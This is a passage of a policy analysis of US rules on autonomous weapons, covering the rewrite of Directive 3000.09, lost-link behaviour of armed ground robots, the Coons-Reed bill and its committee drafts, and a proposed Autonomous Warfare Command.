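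Under the memorandum's definition, a robot that kept choosing targets while its link was jammed would not be controllable, because nobody could monitor or correct it. This is a better argument for restoring a lost-link rule than any in the 2023 directive. It is not conclusive, because the drafters could reply that the policy requires AI to be "designed" to be controllable and that the robot was controllable when it left the base.

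The president's memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy, but it does not contain the words "human judgment". The lieutenant who approves the roadside gun for the night is part of the chain of command, so a directive that required only respect for the chain of command could allow the gun to choose every target after that. The drafters may well keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the memorandum does not require them to.

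Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the rewrite may relax the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk uses "while retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". Relaxing the standard for those uses is plausible, but the current directive has no human-in-the-loop requirement to retain, though it is commonly thought to. Just Security argued in July that the definitions need updating, not an overhaul. That seems right for ground robots, where the hard cases concern a few phrases, such as "specific target group" and "defending".

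Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions on 12 June and asked for answers within two weeks. They included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department would balance speed against enemy manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to limiting civilian harm.

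His most original point is that an enemy might deliberately trick an American robot into shooting civilians in an allied country. The ally might then close its bases to US forces, which could hurt the United States more than losing the robot. Ground robots seem especially vulnerable to this, because they would operate among the ally's people and a decoy can be as simple as a plywood tank. None of the six questions mentions lost links. When NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week, he had not received a reply.

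Others are less worried. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, regardless of the new text. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any AI policy could be out of date within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. His point supports the yearly reviews Trump ordered.

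### What current leaders say about lethal decisions

Current leaders' statements are much firmer than the written policy. In April 2026, Trump told Time that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, calling it a decision that a president has to make. He seems to have meant decisions at his own level, and no president will approve individual bursts of machine-gun fire. His memorandum two months later did not turn the remark into a rule.

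A defense official told NOTUS in June that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may accurately describe practice, depending on which decisions count as critical. But the official also attributed this position to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service had addressed this common error three months earlier. The mistake is a little alarming because the department is rewriting the directive. A reader who believed the statement would think the rewrite could remove a human-in-the-loop requirement, and might miss the removal of a requirement the directive actually contains.

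Hegseth's instructions of 9 January 2026 on AI were mainly about speed and suppliers. In the memo, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people want. The memo dealt with AI across the department, so it would be unfair to read the line as permission for robots to fire on the wrong target. Still, officials who took it seriously would find it harder to delay a weapon over incomplete testing.

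Hegseth also ordered companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A firm that sold the Army targeting software therefore could not keep its own switch for turning off an autonomous mode. There are good military reasons for this, but it leaves the Pentagon and Congress to set the limits on such a mode.

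Retired officers from the Army's robot programs still describe human control as the American approach. Coffman, who ran the early RCV tests and retired as a lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace humans and that the US military is not using it that way. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The countries differ more in intention than in rules, because the directive would let the United States build such a weapon too if senior officials approved it.

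Other senior officials have been less categorical than Coffman or Admiral Cooper, who promised in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Combined with Coffman's claim about what those competitors are building, this comes close to an argument for building such weapons too. An officer's promise of human control may be sincere, but the department has reserved the right to change its policy.

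### Targeting doctrine

The Pentagon can also change what a soldier's decision involves without amending the directive. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, citing internal documents, that the department had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, says the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

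Targeting doctrine guides the staffs who choose what to attack, often far from the front, while the directive governs weapons. Both could apply to an armed robot. Suppose software at a headquarters proposes four trucks as targets, a busy staff officer approves the list, and a robot's operator loads it as a specific target group. The robot is semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, even though the operator may never have looked at the trucks. Oliverio reported that witnesses at the September hearing on military AI had a similar fear, that human approval would come too late and too fast to control anything.

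### Bills that would put the rules into law

Only Congress can create a rule that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which it finished on 10 June. The rules largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, Liang reports, so the subject is less partisan than Gallego's letter might suggest.

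The Coons-Reed bill would make it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with rigorous human oversight. It is stricter than the current directive in some places and looser in others.

| Question | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| When is the first review? | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves? | Three officials, each time | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
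| How long does approval last? | Until something changes substantially | Three years |
| What can officials waive? | The senior review, for urgent military need | The updated legal review before fielding, in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |
| What does an exempt anti-drone gun on a robot avoid? | Only the senior review | The review and the bill's rules on monitoring and testing |
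| Can a robot choose targets with nobody monitoring it? | Yes, if senior officials approve | Only if it is safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects |

Requiring the first review before prototyping would cover experimental vehicles, which can now be built without one. An Army office would have to ask before trying target-selecting software on a robot. This would cause delays, and some offices would no doubt argue that their prototype was only a demonstration.

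The change in who approves is less welcome. The under secretary for policy, whose office is responsible for the directive, now has to agree both times. The bill would leave the decision to one official, whose main job is to develop new technology. Emil Michael, who holds that post, is also the department's chief technology officer. This need not make him careless, but no one with a different job would have to agree to the weapon.

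The bill classifies autonomous weapons by the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 weapons would pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons a moderate to high risk. This does not settle the argument over "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the bill appears intended to. An armed ground robot would plainly be Level 2, but the Army would still not know whether a soldier had to approve each target.

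The bill's most important provision for a jammed robot would require people to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. A weapon without continuous monitoring could qualify for an exception if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the defense committees, and no committee objected within 30 days. The roadside gun would have great difficulty qualifying, because the supervised alternative is the same gun connected to its operator by cable. A court might strike down the committees' veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law.

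One provision seems to contain a drafting error. It lets the under secretary "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year", but the senators presumably meant no longer than a year. As written, the provision would weaken legal review more than the missing exception in the 2023 directive does.

The committee's version would also require weapons to have a way for people to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to Liang. If the link were down, a fail-safe that returned the gun to manual control would in practice make it hold fire, because the gunner could not control it. This requirement could therefore restore much of what the 2012 rule on lost links did. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure that weapons work as expected, although this year's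 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent need, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. The Army could have difficulty naming someone responsible for terminating force when a robot's communications are jammed, because nobody could then stop its gun.

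Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Horowitz was not worried about the rewrite, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that makes humans central to decisions about force. As of July 2026, the House and Senate texts were still committee drafts, and Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate version would win final passage.

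### What a new command could change

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy and equip that the Army and other services hold. Officials are to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December, and the command should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

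Nothing announced so far would give the command control of the senior review. Under the 2023 directive, its robots would need the same three approvals as the Army's. But an earlier proposal for a robotics command included special authority over testing and limited authority over purchasing, according to DefenseScoop. If the new command gets both, it could buy a robot, judge its tests and press for its use. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth had also created a manager for the Pentagon's unmanned systems, so several offices may soon have a claim to decide when a robot is ready.

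Creating a combatant command requires a law. If Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, their memo states that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could not delegate a power that belongs to Congress, but Pentagon policy created the senior review, and he could use the overdue rewrite to move it. A directive that let the new commander approve autonomous weapons would speed up approval and put the decision with someone who knows the machines well, but that officer would also have the strongest reason to approve them.
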